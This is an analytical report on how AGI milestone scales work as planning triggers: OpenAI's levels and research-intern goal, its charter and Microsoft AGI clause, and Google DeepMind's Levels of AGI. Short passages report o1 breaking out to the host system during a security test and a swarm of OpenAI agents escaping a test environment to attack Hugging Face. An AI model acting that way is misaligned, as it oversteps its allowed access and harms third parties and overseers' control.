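| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in July 2024 |
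| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organisations | AI that can do the work of an organisation | The same |

The two versions set different standards. A program that books a restaurant table takes actions, but it doesn't work for several days. A program that checks an inventor's calculations aids in invention without coming up with anything new.

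At the meeting, OpenAI's leaders put the company on level 1 and close to level 2. They may have had an internal way to judge this, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a test for any level, a passing score, or the name of anyone who decides. To judge level 2, for example, an outsider would need to know which problems count as basic and how many of them a system must solve. The company also said it might change the levels after hearing from employees, investors and its board.

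Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the term AGI does not appear on the list. OpenAI's charter defines AGI separately, as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it would claim AGI at level 4, level 5 or some later level 6.

### Where OpenAI has placed its models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put o1 at the beginning of level 2, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). He said the step from level 1 had taken a while, but that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly". Around the same time he said OpenAI was trying to stop talking about AGI as one general thing, and had adopted the levels because the term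 AGI had become overloaded.

Altman's own explanation of the levels was no clearer. The Axios account of his talk describes level 4 AI as able to help discover new information. Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, apparently about the same talk, describes it as capable of new scientific discoveries, which is a much stronger claim.

Altman was right, at least loosely, that agents would follow soon. During 2025 OpenAI released its browser agent, Operator, and Deep Research, which compiles reports from online sources. That autumn it updated its coding agent, Codex, to handle day-long tasks, according to The Rundown AI's *The State of AI with Rowan Cheung*. No known statement gives the date OpenAI reached level 3. An outsider using the short description could choose Operator's release in January 2025. Even a day-long task is too short to meet the fuller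 description, which puts level 3 in 2026 at the earliest. The choice of wording therefore moves the milestone by about a year.

OpenAI's claims about innovation are even vaguer. Briefly's *'AI models are capable of novel research'* takes its title from a 2025 interview with Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (September 2026) wrote that reasoning models were "starting to push the boundaries of science", but did not connect this with level 4.

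OpenAI seems to have stopped using the scale in public. When someone asked Altman in October 2025 when AGI would arrive, he again called the term overloaded, but this time he offered a dated research goal instead of the levels, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Neither *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which set out the company's plans in June 2026, nor Pachocki's September essay mentions the levels. OpenAI's slogan for the Astra release, quoted in the title of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), mentions AGI but no level. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, suggested that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, was OpenAI's "new AGI".

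OpenAI may still use the scale internally, and it is not known to have announced its withdrawal. But an organisation that chose level 4 as its trigger in 2024 will probably never hear OpenAI announce that the level has been reached.

### Do the levels arrive in order?

Reaching one level of a scale can give early warning of the next only if the levels come in a known order. One early critic doubted that OpenAI's would, because they describe different abilities. Many people can act on someone's behalf for days but cannot solve doctorate-level problems, and many grocery shops and taxi firms operate without anyone who can. Similarly, developers might build an AI that can run an organisation but cannot innovate, or one that can innovate but cannot work alone for days. Pachocki seems to have reached a similar view. According to *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, a summary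 of an OpenAI podcast, he said that milestones such as fluent conversation once seemed to point towards AGI but turned out to be distinct capabilities.

Events have mostly supported the critic. Altman placed o1 only at the start of level 2, yet it could already take actions that nobody had planned. In one security test, the software o1 was supposed to attack had stopped running, so the model scanned the network, gained access to the host system and found the information it needed there.

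Systems also aided discovery before they could work alone for days. Around the time Pachocki called the models capable of novel research, he said Deep Research could work unsupervised for 10 or 20 minutes. Narrower systems had helped much earlier, so if "aid in invention" is the standard, AI reached level 4 before ChatGPT reached level 1. In 2020, MIT researchers identified the antibiotic compound halicin with a neural network that could not hold a conversation.

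OpenAI could reply that level 4 means a general system that does the inventing itself. Such a system would probably need the endurance of level 3, since a research project can involve weeks of experiments and dead ends. On this reading, the levels may well be reached in order, but it becomes much harder to say when level 4 has arrived. A scientist who uses an AI chooses the problem, discards most of the suggestions and checks the rest, and people will disagree about how much of the result to credit to the AI.

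Suppose an organisation had decided in 2024 to draft a new plan at level 3 and put it into effect at level 4. On the loose reading of level 4, AI would have reached that level before level 3, so there would have been no plan to put into effect. On the strict reading, the organisation might still be arguing about whether AI had reached level 4 while AI systems were already speeding up research. It would do better to treat the two levels as unrelated events and prepare a response to each. For example, it might fund better monitoring when agents arrive, whether or not any AI has invented anything.

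### Human-level AI or superintelligence

The same critic objected that the upper levels describe superintelligence under the name of human-level AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains. He distinguishes minds that are faster than ours, minds that are better in quality, and systems that outperform us by combining many smaller intelligences. The critic thought level 2 arguably described the first kind, since a machine that solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate would solve them much faster. Level 4 might describe the second, and level 5 the third. The critic conceded that OpenAI might only have meant systems as capable as people or human organisations, but thought the five descriptions then looked more like different applications of AI than successive levels.

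The argument is weak for level 2, because solving basic problems quickly falls well short of outperforming the best minds in many domains. It is also weak for level 4, because human inventors come up with new things too. It is much stronger for level 5, because no individual can do the work of a large organisation. In March 2026 Pachocki described data centres that might eventually take over the work of entire corporations such as OpenAI or Google, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. Part of OpenAI's work is building more capable AI, so a system that could do all of it could presumably build its own successors. However, the description of level 5 also covers an AI that runs a corner shop, since a shop is an organisation too.

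The scale is easier to defend as a way to give staff and investors a rough idea of what the company plans to build, because that does not require a test for each level. Someone who heard the list in July 2024 would have expected reasoning models first and agents soon afterwards, which is what OpenAI released. In its report on the original scale, Axios welcomed the company's effort to define a vague term but warned that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to specify as AGI itself. Goldman suspected that the vagueness suited OpenAI, because a company on the verge of level 2 appears neither to be falling behind nor to be racing ahead. Even if this suspicion is unfair, the levels are too vague for deciding when a foundation should cancel its scholarships.

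### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI's public statements now use goals with dates instead of the levels. In October 2025 Altman said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

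OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements, many of which track how much its staff use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the second figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The time an agent spends on failed attempts presumably counts towards the total.

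The figures on success are more useful. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the definition, since an intern works under direction. However, an eight-hour task is only one working day, and the definition refers to a few days. It also sets no minimum success rate.

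Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The company also had a public deadline to meet that month. In its favour, OpenAI described its methods, called the measurements preliminary and published the unflattering figure on interventions.

The second goal has a firm date, but its description has changed. In October 2025 the goal was a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. By June 2026 Altman and Pachocki said only that AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its own researchers. In September OpenAI described a researcher that works under human supervision, while Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI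 details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described a system that could set its own research questions. If AI did 40% of OpenAI's research under close supervision in March 2028, the company would arguably have met the June description but not the October one.

### Levels or research goals as triggers

The levels fail the test of agreement more clearly than either Metaculus question, since they have no resolution criteria and nobody to decide whether a level has been reached. The research goals are somewhat better because OpenAI has published a definition of the intern with figures that outsiders can debate, and says it will keep reporting its progress. An organisation could turn the second goal into a usable trigger by writing its own version now. For example, it could require that agents complete research tasks of two weeks or more without intervention at least 80% of the time, and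 that an outside evaluator check a sample. However, only OpenAI can supply most of the evidence.

Levels 3 and 4 might have come early enough to act as triggers if anyone could have said when they arrived, while level 5 would probably come too late. The intern's timing can be checked against OpenAI's target of March 2028 for the automated researcher. The organisation in the earlier examples needs 18 months to respond, so if it had accepted OpenAI's claim about the intern at once, it would be ready that same month. If its experts argue for six months first, it will be ready in September 2028. The target is not a known danger date, and how quickly automated research would speed itself up is a separate question. Still, the intern leaves so little time to spare that an organisation worried about automated research should start its review on the basis of OpenAI's claim and examine the evidence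 during the review.

The research goals are also more closely linked to risk. Altman and Pachocki expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. It hopes the same systems will help with safety research. The levels describe general ability, and OpenAI has used other measures to judge danger. In 2024 it rated o1 "medium risk" on a separate safety scorecard. In August 2026 it tightened security around Astra because of early evidence of critical hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

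Neither the levels nor the research goals cover every danger. In July 2026, weeks before OpenAI claimed to have reached the intern milestone, a swarm of its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. A safety organisation that works on cyberattacks would therefore have needed a trigger based on hacking ability. Pachocki later wrote that an AI can be very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them.

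## AGI as a trigger in OpenAI's charter and its Microsoft contract

OpenAI is not known to have said what it would do on reaching any of its five levels, but it did attach consequences to AGI in two other documents. In its charter, it promises to help a rival that gets close to AGI first. Under its contract with Microsoft, the arrival of AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights. Neither condition is known to have been met, and the contract no longer contains an AGI trigger.

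### The charter's promise

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but the charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

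The definition is hard to apply. *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a Reuters column from early 2026, raises the questions of whether anyone could measure such performance before companies put the system to work, and what happens if laws or ethical worries slow its use. The word "most" is also ambiguous. Suppose desk jobs make up 45% of all jobs and 60% of all wages. An AI that outperformed people at every desk job and nothing else would be AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs. The standard may also move as AI improves, because work that AI makes cheap becomes a smaller part of the economy.

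The charter's condition is unusual because it can hold before AGI exists, whereas the Metaculus questions and OpenAI's levels all describe abilities that a system already has. A better-than-even chance of success within two years means the median forecast for the rival's success is less than two years away. This timing suits the promise's purpose, because a promise to stop racing can only work before someone has won.

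It also leaves more time to respond. Suppose the rival has exactly a 50% chance of success within 24 months, and the same chance of succeeding in each month until it does. Its chance of success is then about 29% within 12 months and 41% within 18. If the danger comes with AGI itself, the organisation in the earlier examples, which needs 18 months to respond, would be ready in time in about 59% of cases if it acted at once. If its experts argued for six months first, it would be ready in 50% of cases. If it waited for AGI to arrive, it would never be ready in time.

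The condition is hard to verify because nobody can observe a probability. If OpenAI's staff put a rival's chance of success at 40% and the rival put it at 60%, nobody could tell from the outcome who was right, because both estimates allow for either result. OpenAI would also have to make its estimate without seeing most of the rival's unpublished research. A safety organisation that wanted to copy the condition could at least name in advance whose forecast it would use.

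### Does the promise still stand?

On paper, the charter still applies after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, which turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office called the charter one of the key concessions the office had obtained, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain, which campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, was pleased but pointed out that the promise is not legally binding because it is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation.

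The charter's promise to help a competitor used to have more force. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit arm, which put the charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. Directors of the new company have to ignore shareholders' financial interests only on safety and security issues. OpenAI has not explained publicly what those issues include, so it is unclear whether helping a competitor would count. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise as a safeguard against racing, along with a cap on shareholders' returns that OpenAI has since removed.

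In April, Altman (2026) set out a new list of principles in *Our principles*, which leaves out the charter's promise to stop competing. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the charter in one respect, because the other project doesn't have to be ahead of OpenAI. But Altman does not say what condition would start such a period. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded from the omission that OpenAI would no longer step aside. This probably goes too far, since OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June.

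In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it remained committed to the promise, and to describe how it was preparing to keep it. OpenAI is not known to have replied. The campaigners did not argue that a rival had already met the condition, and OpenAI is not known to have published an estimate of any rival's chances of meeting it.

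OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Someone could argue that a rival has already met this condition. Altman called AGI a "near-term thing" in an early 2026 interview that Reuters cites, and if he was right, a rival with similar technology must also have been close to it. OpenAI could answer that it was closer itself, or that the rival was not safety-conscious enough, and the charter names nobody else to judge. OpenAI has also welcomed the world to the "AGI era" with its own model, Astra. If that was a claim to have built AGI, no other project can get there first, and the promise has lapsed without taking effect.

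### The board's decision and the profit test

From the start, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI's own board determine when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the later versions of the clause from that phrase. Any AGI system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, according to a company description quoted by Fortune (2024). The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI would have governed the technology and could have decided not to sell it.

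The clause was therefore intended for safety, to keep a technology that might change the world out of the hands of a single profit-driven company. It also let OpenAI's board cut off OpenAI's main backer by applying a term that nobody had defined precisely. That mattered little in 2019, when AGI seemed remote and, by one account, everyone laughed at the clause.

In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the companies added a financial test. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the test required systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which draws on a later report, the contract called this milestone "sufficient AGI", and Microsoft's own share of the profits was initially $92 billion. OpenAI's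 board would still decide whether the company had reached the milestone, but Microsoft had to approve the method.

The system did not actually have to earn the money, which made a large difference to the timing. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, and it would not have met a test based on actual profits until years after that.

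The new test protected Microsoft from a sudden declaration of AGI by setting a figure of $100 billion and giving Microsoft a veto over the method. But what an AI could earn depends on its competitors and the period allowed, as well as on its abilities. A system that could earn $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in twenty years but not in ten, and the press reports mention no period. The test is also a poor sign of danger, because a system that could design a pathogen might earn nothing, and a popular shopping assistant might earn $100 billion without being able to hurt anyone.

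By June 2025 the clause was part of a larger negotiation, in which Microsoft was also withholding its approval for OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause and OpenAI refused, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). Each chief executive took a view of AGI that suited his company's position in the talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that AGI was within sight, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed such claims as benchmark hacking and proposed 10% annual growth in the world economy as the real test. One possible compromise was to replace AGI with artificial superintelligence, which would have postponed the trigger without defining it more clearly.

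### The expert panel and the end of the clause

The two companies settled on 28 October 2025. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Six months later they amended the agreement again, and Microsoft announced terms in which AGI no longer appears:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI, though spread over a longer period | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
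| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Cloud services that can offer developers access to OpenAI's models | Only Microsoft's Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any |

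With the panel in place, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. The October terms also made less depend on that decision, since Microsoft would keep the models and products after AGI. The decision still affected OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which were about 20% of its revenue. On a hypothetical revenue of $50 billion, $10 billion a year would have depended on the panel's verdict.

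The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* objected that the companies had published neither the panel's criteria nor its members. The panel could have settled a dispute between the companies, but outsiders could not predict its verdict. It also could not start an inquiry until OpenAI declared AGI. In late 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. No formal declaration is known to have followed, so a public claim by the chief executive apparently did not start the process.

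The October terms also removed most of the original safety purpose. Not For Private Gain noted with regret that the nonprofit kept its powers over safety decisions and the appointment of directors but lost any other right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence now covered AGI, so OpenAI could no longer keep AGI off the market simply by declaring that it had been achieved.

On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did not help outsiders apply the definition, which the companies still had not published. Around the same time, Altman said OpenAI was no longer making deals that would end when it reached AGI.

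The amendment of 27 April applied the same policy to the Microsoft deal. OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* called an apparent reference to the AGI clause. Willison concluded that the clause was dead. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that no contractual trigger remained. The companies had replaced an ambiguous trigger with a clear date, the end of 2030, which is unrelated to progress in AI.

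### Contracts and self-imposed triggers

Other industries have found triggers that are clear and informative. The Reuters column compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane occurs. Vague terms led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a hurricane in 2008, and the industry moved towards triggers that anyone can measure, such as wind speed at a given place. Buyers of biotechnology companies similarly promise extra payments if the US regulator approves a drug by a certain date.

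These triggers only approximate what the parties care about. A slow, wet storm can flood a city while the wind stays below the threshold, and insurers call the chance of such a mismatch basis risk. A safety organisation that replaces "AGI" with a test score accepts the same kind of risk, but can reduce it by choosing a test of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks.

A contested definition of AGI may be less of a problem for a safety organisation than the Microsoft contract suggests. OpenAI stood to gain whatever Microsoft lost, so each had a reason to fight over any imprecise wording. A foundation deciding whether to cancel its scholarships has no such opponent, so its staff could agree on a rough reading of "most economically valuable work" and use it in good faith. They could also respond in stages and reverse a mistake, whereas the panel's verdict would have ended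 Microsoft's payments outright.

An organisation that sets a trigger for itself has nobody to enforce it. Under the contract, Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and would have quickly challenged a doubtful declaration of AGI. The promise in OpenAI's charter is closer to a safety organisation's situation. Its vague wording has not led to a dispute, and OpenAI has never had to say how close any rival is to AGI. Staff at a foundation may be just as slow to ask a question whose answer could end their own projects. The foundation could ask two named outsiders every January whether the condition holds, and start the review by default if they disagree.

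An organisation should not rely on another company's contract to trigger a change in its safety strategy. If it had adopted the expert panel's verification of AGI as its trigger in October 2025, it would have lost that trigger within six months, for commercial reasons unrelated to safety. The panel's verification might have looked like an excellent external signal at the time because OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to accept it despite their opposed interests.

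One safeguard from the restructuring has worked without any definition of AGI. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and Not For Private Gain reports that he said nobody at the company had pushed back. However, the public does not know what prompted the delays, and because the power depends entirely on the committee's judgement, other organisations have no signal to plan around.

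## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind published its scale in November 2023, eight months before OpenAI's levels became public. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, also titled *Position*) compares AI systems with percentiles of skilled adults, so most of its levels have a numerical standard, which OpenAI's lack. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have since used one of these levels to describe the kind of system they are preparing for, a rare case of a published AGI milestone appearing in a safety plan.

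### Six principles and a grid

The authors reviewed nine earlier definitions, among them the Turing test and the one in OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge a system by what it can do, whatever goes on inside it. It need not be conscious or think as people do.
2. Consider both generality (the range of tasks it can do) and performance (how well it does them).
3. Require cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
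4. Count what a system could do. A demonstration is enough, even if nobody has put the system to work.
5. Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even if these are hard to score.
6. Describe a path with several levels instead of a single endpoint.

The third principle does not require physical tasks, so it avoids the delay that Metaculus's harder question adds by requiring a system to assemble a model Ferrari. The fourth considers what a system can do, not how it is deployed, so a system can reach a milestone before AI has replaced any workers. The fifth calls for real-life tasks, which are harder to score because they often need a person to judge the result, and judges disagree.

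The levels form a grid, with performance in the rows and generality in two columns:

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
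| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. To rate a system's written English, for example, testers would compare it with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level by meeting its standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. Google DeepMind renamed the virtuoso level "exceptional" in 2025 without changing its threshold.

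### Where Google DeepMind has placed its own and other models

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but still at the emerging level on most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore classed the models as "Emerging AGI". They called their placements approximate because a firm classification would need a standard set of tests. They later added Google's Gemini, released that December, at the same level.

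"Levels of AGI" also places other definitions on its scale. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the models of 2023 were already AGI, which fits level 1. Most older definitions fit level 2, while the one in OpenAI's charter is closer to level 4. Someone who announces "AGI" could therefore mean anything from an existing chatbot to a system that equals the top 1% of professionals. Asking which level they mean would at least expose the disagreement.

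Google DeepMind is not known to have formally assigned a level to any model released since Gemini. The current version of the paper cites a safety paper from April 2025, so it has been revised since then, but its grid contains no general system newer than Gemini. The nearest thing to an update is *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which puts the systems of about 2024 no higher than Emerging AGI. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, but the paper does not announce a company position. An organisation that chose competent AGI as its trigger in 2023 has had to judge for itself whether the models of 2026 have reached that level.

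### What the percentiles leave open

It is difficult to judge which level an AI system has reached because Morris and colleagues described what a benchmark should contain but did not choose the tasks. They thought building one would be very complex and should involve people from several organisations and disciplines. They also left open how many of the tasks a system has to pass. In one place they refer to the majority of the benchmark, and in another they expect the figure to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. Since AI systems perform unevenly across tasks, the same system can be at different levels depending on which threshold is used.

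Showing that a system has not reached a level is much easier than showing that it has. A sceptic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Supporters have to show success across a broad benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks, until the remaining failures are too specialised to matter in practice. Sceptics can therefore keep objecting long after a system has become capable enough to worry a safety organisation.

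The choice of comparison group can change the rating just as much. In a group of 100 adults, ten of them programmers, a system might write better code than six of the programmers and all 90 other adults. It would rate as expert compared with all the adults, because it beats 96% of them, but only as competent compared with the programmers, because it beats 60% of them. Morris and colleagues clearly intend the second comparison. But *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes the same thresholds as shares of people outperformed and does not mention skill. It also rates AlphaGo, the Go program, as superhuman, although Morris and colleagues put it one level lower. Careful readers already disagree about how to rate a program that plays one board game, so they are unlikely to agree about a system that does most office work.

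Another open question is whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI. "Levels of AGI" suggests that this may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, the fair comparison is a driver with modern safety aids, since the car would replace such a driver. By the same logic, testers should compare an AI programmer with programmers who use AI assistants. But the human standard would then rise as assistants improve, and a system could become far more dangerous without moving up a level.

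Testers also have to decide how much help to give the AI system. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that produced its best images. The higher rating is safer for judging danger, since a determined attacker will learn to write better prompts.

Finally, nobody outside Google DeepMind has a role in the rating. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims about AGI, praises the framework for making generality explicit and specifying what part autonomy plays. But it objects that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks, and that certification remains tied to the company. Google DeepMind would then be grading its own models, as OpenAI did when it announced its research intern.

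### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the framework for treating generality as either narrow or general, and propose a graded scale instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate AI agents, their scale has five levels of generality.

The criticism is partly unfair, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and a range can be wider or narrower. But their grid has only two columns, narrow and general, so it does not show a system's range growing. A program that could do every kind of computer security work and nothing else would share the narrow column with a spelling checker. If its developer then trained it in law and accounting, it would stay there until somebody decided it was general. The grid would give an organisation no warning of the growth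 before then, whereas a graded scale would record it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile AI systems on four dimensions: generality, autonomy, efficacy (how much effect a system can have on its surroundings) and goal complexity. They give example profiles for AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's self-driving cars. The profiles are useful because different systems need different safeguards. For example, a Waymo car can do far fewer things than a chatbot, but it needs safeguards against killing pedestrians.

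However, a finer scale of generality would still be only weakly linked to danger. The computer security program might be the most dangerous system in existence and still score low on generality. A safety organisation would learn more about the danger from the program's autonomy and efficacy than from its generality.

### Autonomy and its risks

Morris and colleagues also treat autonomy separately from ability, because a company can build a very capable system and still choose not to let it act alone. Their second scale describes how people and AI share the work. For each step, they predict what kind of system will make the arrangement workable and give examples of the risks it brings:

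| Autonomy level | Division of work | Systems likely to make it workable | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None needed | Existing risks |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI, emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
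| 3: Collaborator | People and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI, competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread loss of purpose |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Virtuoso AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend), concentration of power |

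*Levels of AGI* also links risks to its levels of ability. Below expert AGI, the researchers expect most harm to come from what people do with AI. Expert AGI would bring economic disruption, though it would make fewer mistakes than weaker systems. They think concerns about human extinction are most likely to arise at the levels of virtuoso AGI and superintelligence, when a system might outperform the people in charge of it across a broad range of tasks and deceive them. They present this as a first sketch and call for a more complete analysis.

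Dangerous AI behaviour seems to have arrived before the level that "Levels of AGI" associated with it. The 2023 paper listed fully autonomous AI as not yet available but likely to arrive with virtuoso AGI. By late 2025, OpenAI's Codex was handling day-long tasks, and in July 2026 a swarm of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Google DeepMind is not known to have placed any of these systems at the virtuoso level, or even at the competent one.

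*Levels of AGI* supports two replies. It predicted that general systems would be uneven, and that this might allow more autonomy on tasks that suited a system's strengths. It also assumed that an AI at autonomy level 5 would act as its developers intended and consult a person when necessary, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face would arguably not qualify. But the second reply makes the level useless as a warning, because an organisation that waited for level 5 in this sense would have to ignore the failures it was worried about.

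An AGI benchmark could link the framework more closely to danger by testing for dangerous abilities. Morris and colleagues lean towards including such abilities, for example deception and advanced biochemistry, although they worry that a public version might help malicious developers to improve those abilities. They suggest including items that match the safety levels in Anthropic's policy, which would tie a score to specific precautions and bring the framework close to Karnofsky's tripwires. No such benchmark is known to exist.

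### The cognitive framework of 2026

Google DeepMind has since tried to supply some of the missing measurements. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide intelligence into ten faculties, based on research in psychology and neuroscience. Three of the authors, including the company's co-founder Shane Legg, also worked on the original levels. Eight of the faculties are basic:

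- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. According to the paper, a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

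The procedure has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate what share of the sample the system beats on each faculty, which gives a profile of its strengths and weaknesses.

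Google DeepMind describes three possible profiles of AI systems. A system below the human median on at least one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though DeepMind would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

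The framework has produced no results so far. The paper profiles only three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests, which they are working with academics to build. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a similar approach and has scored real models. It gives ten cognitive components equal weight in a total score from 0% to 100%, and finds that GPT-4 and GPT-5 lacked many core human abilities. A single number is easier to use as a trigger, but a system could score 90% while being unable to store any new long-term memories, a gap that a profile would make obvious. Burnell and colleagues also say that earlier benchmarks, including *A Definition of AGI*, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

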